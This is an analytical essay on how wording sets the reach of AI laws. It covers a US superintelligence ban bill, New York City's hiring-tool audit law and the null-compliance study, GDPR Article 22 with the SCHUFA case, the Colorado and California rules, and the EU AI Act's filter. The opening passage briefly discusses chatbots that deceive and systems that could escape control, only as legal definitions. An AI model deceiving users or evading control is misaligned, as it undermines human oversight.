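The chatbot needs only one trait to be illegal, and deception looks the hardest to avoid. Almost any chatbot asked to play the murderer in a party game will lie to the other players, often convincingly. The ban would therefore cover the homework helper unless "deceive" is read more narrowly. A court might read it to mean only deception that the user didn't ask for or that could help a system escape control, and the words "could lead to" give some support for that.

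The research trait causes a similar problem. Reason observes that "greatly" modifies only "accelerate", so a system that automates research at all might qualify. This point is harder to answer because the sponsors' own press release described today's models as able to automate research and hack into computers.

The charge is largely correct for general-purpose chatbots built on strong models, but not for AI as a whole, since a spam filter or a weather model has none of the listed traits. Roll Call reports that Casar told reporters the bill would not pause all AI systems. That is true, because the pause has a compute threshold. But it doesn't answer the objection to the precursor ban, which, as Reason describes it, covers any system with a listed trait. A small distilled model on someone's laptop could therefore escape the pause and still be illegal to possess.

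Whether this is overreach depends partly on the system. The sponsors evidently want to stop the leading laboratories from going further, and they cite existing models as the reason. For them, a law that covered only systems already able to overthrow humanity would come too late. The bill is therefore probably meant to cover a laboratory's best research model, but surely not every chatbot that can bluff at a party game. People would still have good reason to worry about the literal wording, because the bill carries prison terms of up to 20 years and punishes recklessness as well as intent. Drafters could narrow the wording by requiring a measured level of ability, or by exempting systems with reasonable safeguards, as the EU did in its ban on systems that can generate intimate imagery.

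The sponsors had already narrowed the main definition once. Sanders and Casar's earlier summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed to cover systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could "easily" modify to do so. A good chatbot arguably matches an average person at most written tasks, so it might have counted as a superintelligence under that wording. The introduced version requires a system to do better than people in most domains. It leaves open whether the comparison is with an average person or with an expert in each field, which could decide whether the strongest current models qualify.

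*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) describes "long odds" for the bill in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The September bill uses that term once and doesn't define it, so a shorter bill would have to supply a definition that separates a system that improves its successors from a coding assistant that an AI engineer uses.

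The US government now officially uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so a ban on superintelligence that used this meaning would cover all AI. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that he would use the word this way because "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (The News International, 2026) reports that he issued an executive order on the day of the accord to rename AI across federal agencies. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes the term agencies use but not the legal definition of AI. The Sanders and Casar bill has its own definition, so it would not ban a federal agency's spam filter just because the agency now calls it "Super Intelligence".

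## Automated hiring tools: when companies decide whether a definition fits them

An employer deciding whether New York City's law on hiring software applies to it has to judge how heavily its recruiters rely on a score, whereas an AI developer can look up how much compute it used. The city has enforced the law, Local Law 144, since 5 July 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) measured how employers responded to the law, which it describes as the world's first to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

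New York City's law covers "automated employment decision tools". According to Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, these are tools that use machine learning or similar techniques to produce a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, and that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in employment. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for race and sex bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

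The auditor's main calculation is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group

In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool selects 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.979. Under a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the employer might face a lawsuit under other laws.

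### How the city narrowed "substantially assist"

Read on its own, "substantially assist" might cover any score that a recruiter finds useful. The city's final rules limit the phrase to employers that do one of three things:

- rely on the tool's output alone
- give the output more weight than any other criterion
- use the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement

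Employers can easily avoid the second condition on paper. Suppose three employers buy the same CV-scoring software and each combine its score with an interview mark and years of experience.

| Employer | Software score | Interview | Experience | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 30% | 30% | Yes |
| B | 40% | 40% | 20% | No |
| C | 30% | 40% | 30% | No |

Employer B gives the software's score the same weight as employer A does. But employer B falls outside the law because it gives the interview as much weight as the score, so the score does not outweigh every other criterion.

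A score's formal weight can also be a poor guide to its influence. Suppose an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the interview 60%, but the interviewers mark nearly everyone alike. If the standard deviation (a measure of spread) is 5 points for interview marks and 20 for software scores, the interview adds 0.6 × 5 = 3 points of spread to the final result and the software adds 0.4 × 20 = 8. The software would largely decide who got the job, but the employer could conclude from the formal weights that the law didn't apply.

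Adding a human reviewer works in a similar way. If the reviewer considers anything besides the score, the employer no longer relies on the score alone. Few recruiters write down how much weight they give each factor, so the employer can say that the reviewer's overall impression counts most, even if the reviewer nearly always follows the software. But under the city's rules, an employer still needs an audit for a tool that only screens CVs at an early stage, even if a person reviews the remaining applicants later, because the applicants the tool rejects never reach that person.

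The city's definition of machine learning also excludes points systems whose inputs and weights a person chose. Transcribing an interview or converting a CV from a PDF doesn't count as producing a simplified output. A "candidate" is someone who has applied for a specific job, so software that searches online profiles for people to invite seems to fall outside the rules.

### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

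In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students acted like job applicants and spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, but didn't submit applications.

| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
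| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students may also have missed some documents. A month after the law took effect, the researchers had found audits from 14 employers. In September, Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* reported that a search by the Cybersecurity Law Report had found only five companies' results.

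The low numbers don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues give seven possible reasons why an employer might have posted nothing:

- It doesn't use a hiring tool of this kind.
- It uses one but hasn't heard of the law.
- It has decided that its tool is outside the definition.
- It is still waiting for an auditor.
- It has an audit but keeps it private to limit its legal risk.
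- It has an audit and notifies applicants by email or post.
- It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

The first reason is lawful and the fifth isn't, but a job applicant can't tell which applies, because the employer's website shows no audit in either case. The researchers call this "null compliance". To calculate a compliance rate, they would have to divide the 18 audits by the number of employers using covered tools, which nobody knows. The rate would be 90% if 20 of the 391 employers used such tools, but 9% if 200 did.

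The researchers also emailed employers, together with the nonprofit Consumer Reports. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City, in order to comply. Another employer published an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered. The study doesn't document any employer changing the weight of a score to escape the definition, but outsiders would find such a change very hard to detect.

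The published audits may also make the tools look better than they are. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in them were below 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because it could help someone sue them for discrimination. A discrimination case could cost far more than a year of fines, which Wright and colleagues calculate at no more than $547,500, or $1,500 a day, although the law doesn't make clear whether fines multiply with each tool or applicant.

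### The state's audit of the city

In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of the city's enforcement. The state's auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 potential violations, while the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). This suggests that the city was missing problems that other officials could find. It doesn't mean that half the companies broke the law, since one company can have several violations and the auditors didn't treat the 17 as proven.

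DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the city handled complaints and checked compliance. The Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted a bias audit. The law relies on complaints, but applicants can't easily complain if they don't know that an employer is using AI.

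The audit made 13 recommendations, and the city agreed to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better inspections could uncover employers that hide their use of a covered tool. They would help less with an employer that openly uses a score but says the interview counts for more. The three-part test still seemed to be in force in early December 2026.

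### "Solely" automated decisions and the SCHUFA case

Article 22 of the GDPR appears to apply even more narrowly, because it limits only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. It has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. On a literal reading, a company could also avoid it by having an employee make the final decision, as long as the employee's review was more than a token one.

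The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When the applicant asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA gave only general information. It argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The Court treated the score itself as the decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, there would be a gap in people's protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency, which understood it, wouldn't count as having made a decision.

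The ruling makes coverage depend on how much the score influences the rejection rather than on who signs it. Companies must still judge that influence themselves at first, and "strongly" is no more precise than "substantially". But an EU applicant can demand information and take the dispute to a regulator or court, whereas Local Law 144 gives applicants no right to sue.

### Colorado's replacement law and California's rules

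Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions about people, including hiring. A factor was substantial if it assisted in the decision and was *capable* of altering the outcome, so an employer couldn't have avoided coverage by showing that its recruiters usually ignored the system's scores.

The 2024 Act never took effect. On 14 May 2026, weeks before its start date, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that applies from 1 January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new law covers technology that "materially influences" a decision. Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Clerical and incidental uses don't count. The law firm Ogletree Deakins considers this a higher threshold than the old one.

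Colorado's threshold is still much lower than New York City's. Its law would cover all three employers in the earlier table if the score affected who got the job. Unlike in New York City, an employer can't avoid the law just by adding a human reviewer beforehand, but an applicant who gets a bad result can ask for human review afterwards.

Ogletree Deakins notes that the law excludes general-purpose language models if nobody has configured or marketed them for the decisions it covers and their usage policies prohibit that use. Read literally, this exclusion might protect a recruiter who violated an ordinary chatbot's terms by pasting in CVs and asking for a ranking. The attorney general could reply that the recruiter's instructions had configured the chatbot for hiring.

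Colorado officials have also had to decide what "more than trivial" means. Their draft rules of August 2026 offered a low and a high threshold, according to *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). An interim draft of 6 October included a presumption about when an output has material influence.

California's rules on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy act, also apply from 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the two states' thresholds "vastly different". California covers technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered tools that substantially *facilitated*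 human decisions, but the state's privacy agency removed that provision before adopting the rules in 2025.

California's test therefore lets an employer avoid coverage by adding a human, but only if that person has a real part in the decision. This is better for applicants than New York's test, because involving that person gives them some protection. But the employer still judges whether its reviewers meet the standard, and a recruiter with 500 CVs to read in an afternoon may not meet it.

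### The AI Act's filter

The AI Act classifies a hiring tool by its intended purpose, so two employers who use the same product as intended get the same classification, even if only one has a recruiter approve each result. In New York City, the two employers can get different classifications.

A provider can still use Article 6(3), which the European Commission calls a "filter" in its draft guidelines. It lets the provider treat a system as not high-risk, although its use appears in Annex III, if the system is meant only to:

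- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment

The Commission wants providers to read these conditions narrowly. Software that converts documents to text, files them in fixed folders and marks exact duplicates could qualify. It would not qualify if it also hid documents or labelled them "useful" or "less useful", since either could influence the decision. A vendor could therefore take its software out of the high-risk class by removing a ranking feature, which would also remove much of the risk.

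Scoring applicants' suitability is profiling, which disqualifies most of the tools that Local Law 144 was meant to cover from using the filter. A less obvious example in the draft is software that looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. It might have qualified for the filter as pattern detection, but it also evaluates recruiters' personal characteristics, so it is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* concludes that the filter offers employers "limited relief".

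The next table applies each rule to the same case. Software scores every CV, and a recruiter reads and rates the same CVs, then averages the score and the rating with equal weight. The recruiter understands the software's score and can disregard it.

| Rule | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | No | The score doesn't outweigh the recruiter's rating |
| GDPR Article 22 | Uncertain | Half the weight might mean "draws strongly" |
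| Colorado, 2024 Act (never in force) | Yes | The score could alter the outcome |
| Colorado, from 2027 | Yes | The score affects the outcome |
| California, from 2027 | No | A qualified human is involved |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Yes, as high-risk | Scoring applicants is profiling |

### Registering the decision not to comply

The biggest difference from New York City is that a provider using the AI Act's filter must write down its assessment before selling the system and register the system in a public EU database. Under the draft guidelines, the assessment has to describe the system's purpose, explain which condition applies and why, and show that the system doesn't profile anyone. National authorities can ask for the assessment at any time, and can fine a provider if they find that it misclassified a system to avoid its duties.

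The Commission proposed abolishing the registration duty in the 2026 amendments. The European Parliament and Council kept it, calling it "crucial" for market surveillance and public accountability, but shortened the form. Providers no longer have to summarize their reasons or list the countries where they offer the system. The public will still be able to see which condition a provider relies on, but only the authorities can demand the full explanation.

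No provider should have had to register such a judgement yet, because the classification rules for Annex III don't start until December 2027. When they do, the database should show how many companies use the filter, a figure that nobody has for New York. It will still miss vendors that decide their products aren't for recruitment at all, because the duty to register applies only to systems whose intended use is on the list.

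### Narrow or broad wording?

Employers' best argument for narrow wording is that a minor use of software shouldn't trigger heavy duties. A yearly independent audit seems excessive for a score that a recruiter glances at and usually ignores. Crenshaw (2026) makes a version of this argument for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asking Colorado to narrow its presumption of material influence to match the statute. Crenshaw also objects that officials haven't estimated what the rules will cost businesses. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, many in the technology industry had warned that the 2024 Act would lead companies to avoid Colorado.

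A narrow audit requirement can also improve behaviour, because some employers will rely less on a score if that lets them avoid an audit. Wright and colleagues accept that letting employers avoid audits this way may serve that purpose. But in New York, an employer can avoid the audit whether it actually relies less on the software or only says it does.

Wright and colleagues would instead cover any system that turns job seekers' data into a simplified score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They describe this as tying the law to the system's purpose, although it depends on the system's output. An inspector could check that output from the software alone, and an applicant would have the same protection at every employer using the system. In Colorado, the privacy group EPIC and two other consumer organisations have also asked for stronger rules.

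The broader wording would overreach somewhat, because employers would have to audit scores that hardly affect anyone. That seems acceptable for a vendor's product that hundreds of employers use, since New York already lets them share an audit under certain conditions. It is harder to justify for a small firm that built its own tool and rarely looks at the results. New York could keep its narrow wording for audits and still require every employer with a scoring tool to publish a short statement of whether it thinks the law applies and why. An applicant who found no audit would then know whether the employer had no tool or had decided that the law didn't cover its tool.
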